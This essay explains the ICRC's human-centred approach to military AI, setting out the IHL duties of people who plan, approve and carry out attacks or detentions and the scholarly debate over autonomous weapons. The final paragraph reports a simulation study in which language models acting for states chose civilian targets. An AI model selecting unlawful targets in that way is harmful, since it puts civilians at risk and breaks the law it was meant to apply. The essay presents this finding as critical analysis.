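# Designing military AI and its rules around the duties of human decision-makers

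## The argument and the terms it uses

The human-centred approach to military artificial intelligence (AI) is the view that people are the legal and moral agents in war, and that armed forces must therefore design and use their tools so that these people can fulfil their obligations. Those obligations come partly from ethics and partly from international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that states mandated through the Geneva Conventions to protect victims of armed conflict, set out this view in a June 2019 paper, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict*. The ICRC concluded that software may have to inform decisions at "human speed" instead of pushing them to "machine speed", at which people can no longer intervene.

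The ICRC does not oppose new military technology as such. It accepts that software which gathers and analyses information quickly may help people comply with the law and spare civilians, but thinks it may also lead them to make worse decisions.

### The argument in steps

The ICRC does not number its premises. Written out, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. The rules of IHL address people. People apply them, and people answer for violations.
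2. For attacks, the rules demand judgements about the case at hand: whether the target is a lawful one (distinction), whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive against the military advantage (proportionality), and what could still reduce that harm (precautions in attack).
3. Nobody can transfer responsibility for these judgements to a machine, a piece of software or an algorithm.
4. A person can make such a judgement only with enough information, some grasp of what the tool is doing, time to think, and the power to say no.
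5. The way engineers build a tool, and the way an armed force uses it, partly settle whether the person has those things.
6. So developers and armed forces must build and use military AI in ways that leave people able to make the judgements, and the rules for military AI must require this, even where it costs speed.

The first three steps appear almost word for word in the 2019 paper. The fourth and fifth are implicit in its list of possible problems between people and machines, such as too little time to intervene. The conclusion here is a little stronger than the ICRC's statement that systems "may need" to work at a human pace.

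There is also an ethical argument, separate from the legal one. The ICRC holds that human agency in decisions to use force upholds moral responsibility and human dignity, and someone could accept that while rejecting the legal premises, or the other way round. The approach also applies to decisions other than attacks, such as whom to detain and for how long. Specific rules of IHL govern those decisions too, and software can inform them in much the same way.

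The conclusion applies to both technology and rules. Developers have to build safeguards into the system itself, so that its user can understand, question and check an output. Rules have to be ones that a person can actually obey. Under IHL, an attacker must foresee and limit the effects of a weapon. If a weapon behaves in ways its user cannot predict, she cannot comply however careful she is, and the sensible rule is one that bars her from using it or confines it to settings where she can predict its behaviour. In comments on draft text before a United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons, ICRC (2026) pointed to a prohibition of this kind, covering use where the weapon's effects "cannot be anticipated and limited as required by IHL". The same draft requires human judgement and control.

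The design of military AI and the rules for its use depend on each other. A clear interface is of little help to an officer whose orders give her only a few seconds to decide. Even if she is ordered to deliberate, she has little to go on when she cannot find out why the software picked a particular house.

The ICRC restated the approach on 11 April 2025 in its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*. The submission gives "human-centred" two meanings, a focus on the people whom military AI may affect and a focus on the duties of those who use it or order its use. It also states the first premise more bluntly, saying that the humans who use a system, not the system itself, must comply with the law. An annex adds 16 preliminary recommendations on decision-support software, some for users and some for developers, covering topics from interface design to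 reviews after an operation.

### The targeting cycle and where AI enters it

The targeting cycle is the process a military follows to turn its aims into an attack and then assess the result. NATO doctrine divides it into six phases, which overlap, and staff go back and forth between them. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof 2018) describes the phases, drawing on the doctrine, courses and exercises Ekelhof attended, and conversations with more than fifty practitioners. An invented case can illustrate them. Analysts suspect that a warehouse on the edge of a town holds rockets.

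Before the cycle starts, politicians in the North Atlantic Council, where the member states sit, set the objectives and approve broad sets of targets, such as air defences or military stores. In phase 1, the joint force commander, who runs the campaign, turns these into concrete tasks. AI could help at this level by simulating how an adversary might respond, but Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, found few details about such strategic uses. Most of their cases concerned later and more practical steps.

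In phase 2, target development, analysts work out what the warehouse does for the adversary. Staff then vet the intelligence, checking that it is correct and up to date, and validate the target against the law and the commander's aims. A component of the force, such as the air component, nominates the target, or proposes it for attack. A board of advisers and representatives discusses it, and the commander approves, rejects or suspends it.

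AI could play a large role here because there is so much raw material to process. Ekelhof reported that analysts watching drone video by eye could process only 10 to 15 percent of it. The US Department of Defense set up Project Maven in 2017 to have software pick out and label objects in that video. More recently, NATO Allied Command Transformation, which develops the alliance's future capabilities, has described a system called Next Generation Targeting that would reduce 10,000 potential targets to a prioritised list of 1,000. If the argument's premises hold, a person must still judge whether attacking each target on that list would be lawful.

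In phase 3, specialists match a weapon to the warehouse and estimate the civilian harm. Software has long done some of these calculations. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a newer example, Palantir's Target Workbench. Its optional AI scans data sources for signs that civilians or civilian infrastructure are at risk. In the invented case, it might find a post about families sheltering next to the warehouse. This is the most benign form of decision support and is welcome under the human-centred approach.

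The commander gives final approval in phase 4 and assigns the target to a unit. In phase 5 the unit plans the mission in detail and carries it out, following a sequence that militaries summarize as "find, fix, track, target, engage and assess". Software can offer real-time recommendations in this phase, and autonomous weapons, if the force has them, also operate in it. The crew must still take feasible precautions.

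The phase numbering makes the amount of checking left for phase 5 look more settled than it is. In a reservation printed with NATO's targeting doctrine (2016), Italy maintained that positive identification of the target belongs to phase 5 only in dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that come up outside the plan. The warehouse is a planned target, so on Italy's reading it may already have been identified before the crew acts, in the earlier phases where decision-support software does much of its work.

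In phase 6, the military assesses whether the attack worked and whether it was lawful, and the findings feed back into phase 1. Ekelhof notes that air forces may miss civilian harm unless someone looks from the ground. Armed forces also use AI in this phase. The ICRC's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026) lists the evaluation of effects, along with planning and targeting, among the tasks where they now concentrate their use of it.

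### Who decides

Several people make decisions before a bomb hits a warehouse. An analyst concludes that the warehouse holds rockets, a legal adviser says whether the law allows an attack, a commander approves one, and an operator releases the weapon. International humanitarian law (IHL) addresses those who plan, decide upon and carry out attacks. Here, "decision-maker" means any of these people, as well as a person who decides on detention.

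No one in this chain sees all the information, since the commander did not watch the video and the operator may never have read the file. Ekelhof cites a practitioners' rule of thumb that intelligence staff do 85 to 90 percent of targeting. The figure is rough, but it suggests that much of the judgment happens well before anyone asks the commander for a signature. An error in an analyst's software can then reach the commander looking like an established fact. Nadibaidze and colleagues similarly argue that systems with no direct link to force, such as those for logistics or intelligence processing, can produce outputs that influence later decisions about whom to attack.

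Premise 4 therefore has to hold for several people involved in a decision. A force could give its commander a full hour and an excellent briefing and still fail if the analyst who nominated the warehouse had no way to question the software's output.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

An AI decision-support system analyses data and gives people assessments, predictions or recommendations, but a person still decides. An autonomous weapon system, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI distinguishes the two in nearly the same terms. Sowemimo (2026) quotes a very similar US Department of Defense definition of autonomous weapons and treats it as narrower than the ICRC's because it leaves out decision-support software. That contrast seems overstated, since the ICRC's 2024 report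 on contemporary armed conflicts also treats such software as a separate question.

Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems can each be built with or without AI, so AI does not distinguish them. Air-defence systems with autonomous modes are autonomous weapons, even though they generally run on simple, rule-based software. Decision support is also older than AI, and includes programs that calculate an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. The same image-recognition software could serve either purpose, by marking a vehicle on an analyst's screen or by steering a missile into it.

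A system supports a decision if a person uses its output to decide. If the output itself starts the attack, the ICRC would treat the system as an autonomous weapon, whatever its makers call it. This distinction needs attention because some definitions of decision support are broad. For example, the definition in *Beyond Targeting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, includes software that helps to "act upon information".

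Decision-support systems also differ in how much of the thinking they take over. Nadibaidze and colleagues sort them into three types, which a single product may combine. Descriptive systems organise and present past data. Predictive systems might, for example, use a person's contacts to estimate whether he belongs to an armed group. Prescriptive systems recommend a course of action or a weapon. A commander who receives a map of recent truck movements still has most of the judging to do, but if she receives a ranked list with a weapon already matched to each entry, much of it has been done for her. For this reason, Nadibaidze and colleagues warn against assuming that a system supports its user just because it is called a decision-support system.

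International debate has mostly been about the weapons. Dorsey and Bo, in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, urge regulators, militaries and technologists to broaden their focus, and Ekelhof made a similar argument in 2018. She wrote that in a planned campaign people select targets over several phases, largely in phase 2, before launching a weapon, whereas the debate treats target selection as a critical function of the weapon. Self-defence is the exception, because there is no elaborate targeting process when a missile is closing on a ship, and systems such as the American Phalanx gun can detect, track and engage the missile on their own.

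### In the loop and on the loop

A human in the loop must approve an action before it happens. A human on the loop supervises a system that acts by itself, and can intervene. A decision-support system normally has someone in the loop, because its advice has no effect until a person acts on it. An air-defence battery in automatic mode has someone on the loop if an operator is watching and can stop it.

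Some arrangements fit neither label well. Ekelhof describes aircraft whose crew flicks a "consent" switch at the start of the mission, after which the aircraft releases flares and other countermeasures as soon as its sensors detect jamming. The crew did approve, but hours earlier and without knowing what they were approving. Flares are fairly harmless, but if the aircraft released a bomb this way, it would matter a great deal whether flicking the switch counted as approval.

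States tend to argue in broader terms, such as "meaningful human control" or "appropriate levels of human judgment". Ekelhof found no agreement on what these phrases mean, or on whether control should apply to the weapon, some of its functions or each individual attack. Here, "human control and judgement" refers broadly to a person's ability to understand, decide on and limit a use of force.

"In the loop" and "on the loop" describe where a person stands in a sequence of steps. The legal duties concern what she knew, what she weighed and what she did about it, and her position does not answer those questions. As Nadibaidze and colleagues put it, a human in or on the loop does not guarantee any particular quality of involvement. The ICRC conceded as much in 2019, when it wrote that human control would not be sufficient in itself and named four things that can hollow it out:

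- poor knowledge of the system's state at the moment of intervention
- too little time to intervene effectively
- automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output even when other information calls it into question
- a "moral buffer", which lets people shift responsibility onto the system

By 2025 the ICRC was using the term "human rubber stamp" for someone who launches an attack based only on the software's output, without assessing the other information reasonably available.

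Suppose two officers each approve the attack on the warehouse. One has read the vetting file, compared the software's output with other intelligence and asked the legal adviser about the houses next door. The other has seen only a coloured box on a map and had twenty seconds to decide. Both are in the loop, and a log of approvals would contain the same entry for each.

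## What the law requires of people who plan, approve and carry out attacks

*Additional Protocol I of 1977* sets out an attacker's duties under IHL most fully. The treaty supplements the Geneva Conventions and applies mainly to wars between states. Most of the duties are in Article 57. Some apply to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Others, such as the duty to call off an attack, don't specify who must carry them out, so they can apply to anyone able to act, including a pilot.

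The Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence". An officer under fire therefore has the same duties as one who has spent a week planning a strike, although she can usually do much less to fulfil them.

In a hypothetical case, an AI decision-support system screens the buildings in a contested town and flags one as an enemy command post, with a score of 0.87. The building has shops at street level and two floors of flats above. An officer must decide whether to propose it as a target.

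She first needs to know what the score means. Some systems produce scores that only rank cases, so a building at 0.87 resembles a command post more than one at 0.80 does. If the developers have calibrated the score, about 87 of every 100 buildings with that score were command posts in the test data. That figure still depends on how common command posts were in the data. Suppose they made up half of it. A score of 0.87 then multiplies the odds by 0.87/0.13, or about 6.7. If only one in 50 of the buildings screened in this town is a command post, the odds start at 1 to 49 and rise to about 6.7 to 49, which is a probability of 12 percent. This calculation assumes that buildings in the town produce sensor data much like those in the test data did, which may also be wrong.

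### Constant care and verification

Article 57(1) requires "constant care" to spare civilians and civilian objects in the conduct of military operations. These include more than attacks, so the duty begins before anyone has nominated a building as a target, for instance when staff choose a system or set the score above which it nominates buildings. Bruun and Bo (2025), in *‘Constant care’ must be taken to address bias in military AI*, suggest that the duty arguably obliges attackers to take account of the diversity of the whole civilian population. For example, a system might fail to detect people in wheelchairs near a target if its training data contained few of them. They offer this as an illustration and do not report such an error in a fielded system. One building's score cannot show whether the system is suitable for the town where it is used, so whoever introduces it needs to know its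 usual errors and have the time to test it and the authority to withdraw it.

Once a target is nominated, Article 57(2)(a)(i) requires planners to "do everything feasible to verify" that it is a military objective and that no other rule of the Protocol forbids the attack. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time".

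The score is relevant to the first condition at most. If the enemy staff moved out this morning, attacking the building may offer no advantage, whatever the system inferred from last week's radio traffic. The officer also has to check whether special protection applies, for example because one of the shops is now a clinic.

Command posts are easy to misidentify. Bruun and Bo point out that a system that looks for temporary command centres could mistake a peaceful gathering for enemy activity if its training data did not reflect local religious or cultural practices. Twenty cars and a burst of phone calls might indicate a military staff meeting or a wedding. The officer would want to know which signals produced the score and then look for a source that does not depend on them. An imagery analyst who started from the box the system had marked would provide little independent confirmation.

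The Protocol does not define "feasible". A 1980 treaty on incendiary weapons defines feasible precautions as those that are practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military ones, and many states read the word the same way here. On this reading, a force with more means available must do more. Watching the building for an hour is probably feasible if a drone is free, but it may not be if a unit under fire needs the drone. It is less clear whether a force must slow its operations to allow better checks.

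### When doubt remains

Verification often leaves some doubt. If an attacker doubts whether a person is a civilian, Article 50(1) requires the attacker to treat that person as one. Article 52(3) sets a narrower rule for objects. In case of doubt, an attacker must presume that objects "normally dedicated to civilian purposes", such as houses, schools and places of worship, are not contributing to military action. This presumption covers the flats in the example but would not cover a barracks.

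Neither article gives a percentage. In *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), a United Nations court, used a test of reasonable belief. An attacker may not target a person unless it is reasonable, given her circumstances and the information she has, to believe that he is a combatant. The court applied a similar test to objects. The test requires less than certainty, but a score of 0.87 does not automatically meet it, because what the officer may reasonably believe depends on all the information she has. That score is much stronger evidence alongside an intercepted order sent from the building than alongside washing on the balconies, which suggests that civilians live there.

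The United States, which signed the Protocol but never ratified it, used to reject the presumption. The Defense Department's 2015 *Law of War Manual* said that customary law contained no such presumption, in a passage quoted by *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a series of commentaries from the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy at West Point. According to another commentary in the series, the department reasoned that a presumption would demand more certainty than the realities of war allow. The old manual still barred attacks based on merely hypothetical or speculative considerations.

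The US Department of Defense changed its position in July 2023, when it revised its manual to describe a legal duty to presume that persons and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. According to another Lieber Institute commentary, the manual directs US forces to assess targets in good faith, consider the available information and take feasible precautions to verify them. The US position is now much closer to the Protocol's, though how strongly the information has to "indicate" a military objective is still open to argument.

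The core duties are less contested. Distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack are also customary law, which arises when states consistently follow a practice that they regard as binding. Customary law also applies to states outside the treaty. The ICTY treated the general protection of civilians as customary. For precautions, Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation that also works on IHL, cites Rule 15 of the ICRC's study of customary law. Proportionality is Rule 14. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the Protocol, so their forces are bound to these duties mainly by customary law.

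### Judging a decision by what was known at the time

Courts judge an attack by what its planners could have expected, not by its result alone. Article 51(5)(b) refers to harm that "may be expected" and to the advantage "anticipated". The ICTY trial chamber relied on this wording in the trial of Stanislav Galić, the commander of the Bosnian Serb corps around Sarajevo, whom it convicted over a campaign of shelling and sniping. To decide whether an attack was proportionate, the chamber asked what "a reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator" could have expected by making sensible use of the available information.

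Lawyers usually call this person the reasonable military commander. She is in the real commander's situation and has the training and experience that the post requires. Two reasonable commanders may disagree about a close case, and both may be acting lawfully. But the standard does rule out some attacks. One incident in the case was the shelling of a football match in Dobrinja. Half of the victims were soldiers, yet the ICTY found that the attack, as planned, could clearly be expected to cause excessive civilian harm.

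When Germany ratified the Protocol, it declared that a decision must be judged on all the information available to the responsible person at the time, not with hindsight. The ICTY noted that eight other states had made similar declarations and that no party had objected.

The *Galić* test protects an officer who made a mistake despite taking care, but not one who deliberately avoided finding out, because reasonable use of information includes asking for what is within reach. Criminal guilt is a separate matter and requires more than carelessness. Decision-support software can make it harder to say what was within reach. Suppose the system holds a video of children entering the building, but the officer has to go through two menus below the score to find it. In one sense she had the video, but a court might conclude that she did not if she had one minute and nobody had shown her the menus.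 The test does not settle this question, which did not arise in *Galić* because the case concerned mortars and snipers.

### Choosing the means and weighing the harm

Suppose the officer is now satisfied that the building is a command post. Article 57(2)(a)(ii) requires her to take all feasible precautions in choosing the means and methods of attack, to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. She could use a smaller warhead, or hit only the aerials on the roof. She could also change the time of the attack, although at night, when the shops are empty, more people would be at home in the flats. Under Article 57(3), if several targets offer a similar military advantage, she must choose the one where an attack is likely to endanger civilians least. A radio relay in a field outside the town might be such a target.

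A score for how closely a building resembles a command post does not help with any of this. If a different system recommends a weapon, the officer also needs to see the alternatives and the expected harm from each.

The attack may still be expected to kill or injure civilians or damage civilian objects. Under Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii), the commander must not launch it if that harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage she anticipates.

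Suppose another program estimates six civilian deaths. This is useful because her own guess might be much worse. But the attack could be lawful if the command post directs a brigade's artillery and unlawful if it relays messages for a platoon, and the estimate would be six in both cases. The estimate also gives little information about the spread of outcomes. It could mean six almost certain deaths or a one-in-ten chance of killing sixty people in a basement shelter. Both average six deaths, but nothing in the text requires "expected" to mean a statistical average. The program may also leave out injuries, or damage to the pump that supplies the street with water.

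The proportionality test could be written as H ≤ kA, where H is the expected civilian harm, A is the anticipated military advantage and k is the amount of harm that one unit of advantage can justify. Software can estimate parts of H and perhaps of A, but the two have no common unit, and someone has to choose k by judging how much civilian life a military gain is worth. If developers fix k in advance, they make that judgement for every attack without knowing the circumstances of any of them.

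Training a model on past decisions does not solve this problem. The model would predict how earlier officers might have ruled on cases with similar recorded features. If those officers were too permissive, its predictions probably would be as well. It would also miss anything that matters in the current case but that nobody recorded in the earlier ones.

There is a reasonable case for using numbers anyway. An officer who never states how she weighs civilian harm against military advantage still has to weigh them, and she may do it differently when she is tired. A written figure lets someone else notice the inconsistency. The US military has used "non-combatant casualty cut-off values". If a strike was expected to kill more civilians than the cut-off, it needed approval from a higher level. A number can therefore determine who judges a strike while a person still makes the judgement.

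The danger is that people start to treat the cut-off as the legal limit. In *Proportionality under Pressure*, Dorsey (2025) describes these cut-offs as part of a longer trend towards quantifying war, and warns that AI could reduce proportionality to a numerical computation, at greater speed and on a larger scale. She accepts that the same tools can improve commanders' situational awareness and sometimes help protect civilians. Her policy note does not compare officers' decisions with and without such software, so it cannot show how large the effect is. However large the effect is, the cut-off is not the legal limit, because six deaths can be excessive when the cut-off is ten if the military advantage is small enough.

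The officer should also not multiply the expected military advantage by 0.87. She might reason that 87 percent of a large advantage is still large, and approve an attack on a building she has not properly verified. Verification and proportionality are separate duties, so a target's value does not make up for weak identification. If the system is wrong, the attack offers no military advantage, and the supposed staff officers inside are civilians too.

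### Warning, stopping and supervising

Article 57(2)(c) requires effective advance warning of attacks that may affect the civilian population, "unless circumstances do not permit". A warning would let the residents leave, but the enemy staff could leave with them and take their radios. To decide whether the circumstances rule out a warning, the officer needs to know whether the residents would receive the message and have somewhere to go, and the score does not measure either.

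The duty to stop an attack continues after approval. Under Article 57(2)(b), the force must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. The aircrew may be the first to notice. If they see families carrying mattresses into the building, a score of 0.87 that the system calculated at dawn does not justify continuing, even if it is still on the screen. The crew needs a current view of the building and a way to abort that works before impact. If they need permission from a headquarters that takes ten minutes to reply, and the weapon lands in two, they cannot abort in time.

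Article 87 of the Protocol obliges states to require commanders to prevent breaches by the people under their command and, where necessary, to suppress and report those breaches. Commanders must also make sure their subordinates know their obligations, and step in when they learn that a breach is coming. Article 82 requires states to have legal advisers available to commanders when necessary. Suppose the officer's colleagues approve every nomination above 0.85 without looking further. Each approval might look acceptable on its own, so their commander could recognise the practice only from a record of many cases, including what her staff checked and how often they rejected a nomination.

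### What the person needs for each duty

An attacker needs information, time and authority to fulfil the duties in the Protocol, although the Protocol does not list these three things as requirements. The table shows what each duty requires.

| Duty | Information | Time | Power to refuse or stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant care, Art. 57(1) | The system's usual errors; where civilians live and move | To test the system before use and check it again as conditions change | To restrict or withdraw the system |
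| Verification, Art. 57(2)(a)(i) | The signals behind a nomination, their age, and independent sources | To compare the sources | To reject a nomination or send it back |
| Presumption in doubt, Arts. 50(1) and 52(3) | Evidence of civilian status or use | To follow that evidence up | To treat the target as civilian without having to prove the system wrong |
| Choice of means and target, Arts. 57(2)(a)(ii) and 57(3) | Available weapons, timings and other targets, with the harm expected from each | To compare them | To turn down the proposed weapon or target |
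| Proportionality, Arts. 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii) | Expected harm and its uncertainty; the specific military advantage | To weigh them and take legal advice | To refuse even when the estimate is below a cut-off |
| Warning, Art. 57(2)(c) | Whether civilians can receive a warning and act on it | For civilians to leave | To delay the attack |
| Cancelling or suspending, Art. 57(2)(b) | A current view of the target | Between noticing a problem and the last moment to stop | To abort, with equipment that works |
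| Command, Art. 87 | How staff use the system across many cases; signs of breaches | To review those cases | To end a practice or suspend use of the system |

How much time and information a commander needs depends on the situation. A battery commander with a missile heading for her position may have only a few seconds and one radar track, and a reasonable commander could lawfully fire on that basis. An officer considering an attack on a block of flats usually has time to gather more information, unless someone has made her decision urgent for reasons unrelated to the target.

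The duties still apply when the officer lacks information. If she cannot resolve her doubt about whether the flats are being used for military action, Article 52(3) requires her to presume that they are not. If she has no basis for judging whether the harm would be excessive, she cannot claim to have made the judgement that Article 57 requires, even if the casualty estimate is low.

### Detention

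The same analysis applies when a force decides whom to hold. The Fourth Geneva Convention, which protects civilians, allows a state to intern them on its own territory only if its security makes this absolutely necessary, and in occupied territory only for imperative reasons of security. Hackett and Comninos, who work for the ICRC, stress that the decision must concern the individual. Suppose a system gives a man a score of 0.87 for membership of an armed group based on whom he telephones. The score may reflect what members in the training data had in common, and he may be calling these people because he is their plumber. Even if he is a member, the authority has to decide whether his own conduct makes interning him necessary.

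A detainee must also be able to challenge the decision. Article 75(3) of the Protocol entitles him to learn the reasons promptly, in a language he understands. He might be able to answer a list of calls, but not a high score. Hackett and Comninos describe a "double black-box effect", in which the authority cannot fully explain the system's recommendation and also withholds part of what it does know, citing military necessity and confidentiality. They conclude that a system is unlikely to comply with IHL if it cannot give internees meaningful information about why they are detained. In response to the argument that software could be more consistent and impartial than people, they say that it can reproduce and even amplify the bias in its data.

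Captured fighters come under different rules. A force may hold prisoners of war because of their status, without showing that each of them is dangerous. If there is doubt about whether someone who took part in the fighting is entitled to that status, Article 45(1) protects him as a prisoner of war until a competent tribunal has decided, and a classifier cannot make that decision in the tribunal's place.

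Decision-makers usually have more time in detention cases than in an attack, because a detained person is no longer moving around a battlefield and a review can still correct a mistake. Except in criminal cases, Article 75(3) requires release as soon as the circumstances that justified detention no longer exist. The detaining authority therefore has to review the case again using current information, and someone must have the power to release the detainee even if the score is still 0.87.

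## Why the duties stay with people, and who answers for errors

The human-centred argument rests mainly on two legal premises, that IHL addresses people and that nobody can delegate to software the judgements it requires. Lawyers who agree on what Article 57 requires still disagree about how far these premises go and who should answer when an officer relies on software and the attack kills the wrong people.

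### What the text of the law settles

The ICRC rests its legal case on these two premises. Khachatryan, in *Military AI Challenges Human Accountability*, adds that an algorithm has no legal personality and cannot form an intent or stand before a court. States have accepted part of this reasoning. In 2018 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons meets, recognised that humans must retain responsibility for the use of weapon systems.

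Someone could accept all of this and still deny that a person must judge each attack. Article 48 of Additional Protocol I places the duty of distinction on "the Parties to the conflict", meaning the warring sides. Article 57 addresses individuals, but it doesn't say how closely they must examine a target or how long before the explosion they may stop. On this reading, a state complies if its attacks in fact distinguish between soldiers and civilians, and it may divide the work between staff and software as it likes.

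Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, defends a version of this view in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). He argues that the people who write an autonomous weapon's targeting rules have decided to kill whoever fits them, and that the weapon decides nothing because it only carries out those rules. He points out that armed forces have long attacked without picking individual targets. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, seeks any submarine within its range. The Cold War CAPTOR mine could tell Soviet submarines from friendly ones by their sound and fire at the Soviet ones by itself. In barrage fire, gunners fill an area with shells without aiming at anyone in particular.

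Heller is replying here to a 2018 ICRC report on the ethics of autonomous weapons. The ICRC argued that the user of such a weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, or where or when, and so arguably does not apply her intent to each attack.

A helicopter crew that drops a Mark 46 torpedo on a sonar contact in wartime knows that submarines rarely carry civilians, so it can judge the attack fairly well without knowing which submarine the torpedo will hit. This is good evidence that a lawful attack doesn't always need a specific target, but it is weaker evidence for attacks in a town. A profile such as "building with heavy radio traffic" fits taxi offices as well as headquarters, so whoever activates a weapon with that profile can judge very little in advance.

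The wording on proportionality also favours judging each attack separately, because a commander can hardly weigh a "concrete and direct" advantage before she knows what she is attacking. However, several states declared when they joined the Protocol that they measure the advantage of an attack as a whole, which leaves some room for judging a group of strikes together. The ICRC's position that people must make the legal determinations is therefore well supported. The requirement to make them for each attack is an inference from how the rules work, which is convincing for populated areas but doubtful for the open sea.

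### Agency, dignity and what a person can do

The moral case for human decisions does not depend on treaty wording. Christof Heyns, a former UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued that a machine cannot do justice to the gravity of a decision to kill, even if it is more accurate than a person. He thought a person should decide afresh each time, and called the alternative "death by algorithm" (Heyns, 2017).

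The argument from dignity is roughly that anyone an armed force is about to kill has a claim that somebody consider whether he should die. A machine that matches him to a profile doesn't consider this. If no person has either, he dies without anyone having taken his claim seriously, which is wrong however few others die with him. Heller replies that very few soldiers in a firefight think about the implications of taking a life, and that most killing in modern war does not happen face to face. If the dignity objection is sound, much ordinary artillery fire is wrong too, a conclusion that some of the objection's defenders might accept but armed forces won't.

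The objection applies only in part to decision support, because an officer who approves a nomination has made a decision. The residents of the building got the consideration that Heyns asks for if she thought about who lives there, but not if she only confirmed that a box on the screen was red.

Other critics stress what people bring to the decision. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, think it matters that machines have no conception of the value of life and are not sensitive to vulnerability. A soldier can hold her fire out of pity even when she could lawfully shoot. Heller (2025) replies in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* by asking why the capacity for pity should make war less violent overall, since people who feel pity also feel fear and anger.

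A third moral argument starts from the principle that a person has a duty only if she can carry it out. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) lists the usual conditions for moral responsibility, which are autonomy, knowledge, the capability to decide, and the ability to foresee the consequences reasonably well. An officer who has twenty seconds to decide and a score with no explanation fails to meet at least two of these conditions.

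By itself, this principle only excuses the officer. To conclude that someone must give her more time, the argument needs the further premise that a duty does not lapse when an armed force has arranged matters so that nobody can fulfil it. Similarly, a driver who takes a sleeping pill before setting out cannot excuse a crash by saying he was asleep. IHL contains a similar idea in Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, where states undertake to respect the law, and to ensure respect for it, "in all circumstances". With the added premise, this is probably the best of the moral arguments, because it holds whatever one thinks about dignity and however good the machines become.

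Devitt proposes that commanders think through decisions ahead of time using "advance control directives", modelled on the instructions patients leave for a time when they can no longer decide. Commanders would work through a system's likely decisions in slowed-down simulations and then authorise its actions. This meets the condition of capability because it gives them enough time. Whether it meets the condition of foreseeability depends on how closely the battlefield resembles the simulation, and Devitt leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough.

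### Whether machines might comply better

The best-known argument on the other side comes from Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he claimed that robots could eventually behave more humanely in battle than soldiers do, though not perfectly. A robot has no need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until identification is certain, even if the enemy destroys it first. It does not panic, tire or want revenge. It is also free of scenario fulfilment, the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. Arkin's example was the American cruiser *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after mistaking it for an attacking fighter, killing all 290 people on board.

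Arkin's point about self-preservation applies mainly to machines that replace people under fire. An analyst at a headquarters, looking at a building on her screen, can wait without risking her life. The case for replacing her judgement with software has to rest on tiredness, bias and the amount of data, which are real but less dramatic problems.

Heller turned the comparison into a rule that a force may use an autonomous weapon in a given situation only if the state shows that the weapon would comply with IHL at least as well as soldiers would. He thinks weapons may meet this test soon in the air and at sea, but that meeting it in close combat in dense cities could take decades or never happen. He judges by the outcome for civilians and for soldiers who would suffer unnecessarily. If machines that err unpredictably kill fewer civilians than soldiers who err predictably, he sees no moral argument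 for preferring the soldiers.

People's record in combat gives this view some support. Heller points to misidentification statistics from Afghanistan and Iraq as evidence that people are not very good even at telling a tank from a truck. He also thinks machines are easier to train, because they can go through far more situations than recruits can, and because no army can expose recruits to a realistic fear of death, one of the main things that distort their judgement in combat.

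Marta Bo, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, doubts that anyone can carry out the comparison. In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), she notes that there are few statistics on human targeting errors, that states have not agreed on a tolerable error rate, and that a rate measured on one sample may not hold in the next war. Heller concedes that nobody can reproduce combat in a laboratory, but points to psychological studies of decisions under stress and to data on how accurately soldiers shoot. Since he puts the burden of proof on the state, Bo's doubts may in practice count against autonomous weapons, because a state cannot show that its weapon outperforms humans without a human benchmark.

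Bo also argues that complying with distinction and proportionality takes more than recognising and classifying objects. Heller answers that much of IHL depends on visible facts. A soldier in uniform is a lawful target whatever he is thinking, and he has not surrendered until he raises his hands or waves a white flag. Telling a tank from a pickup truck is the same task for a person and a machine. Heller admits that some cases need human judgement, such as two boys playing with toy guns. His reply works reasonably well for distinction when armies wear uniforms, but it does little for proportionality, because no visible fact settles how many civilian deaths destroying a command post would justify.

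Armed forces have begun to try out large language models for planning. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 through 90 simulated crises in which they acted for states and chose targets. All three selected civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 percent. LLaMA 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90, so a force's choice of model matters a great deal. These were off-the-shelf models, and their developers have since released much stronger ones. Answering Heller's question would also require a figure for officers who face the same choices. Even so, the results undermine any assumption that software complies with the law simply because it does not act out of fear or anger.

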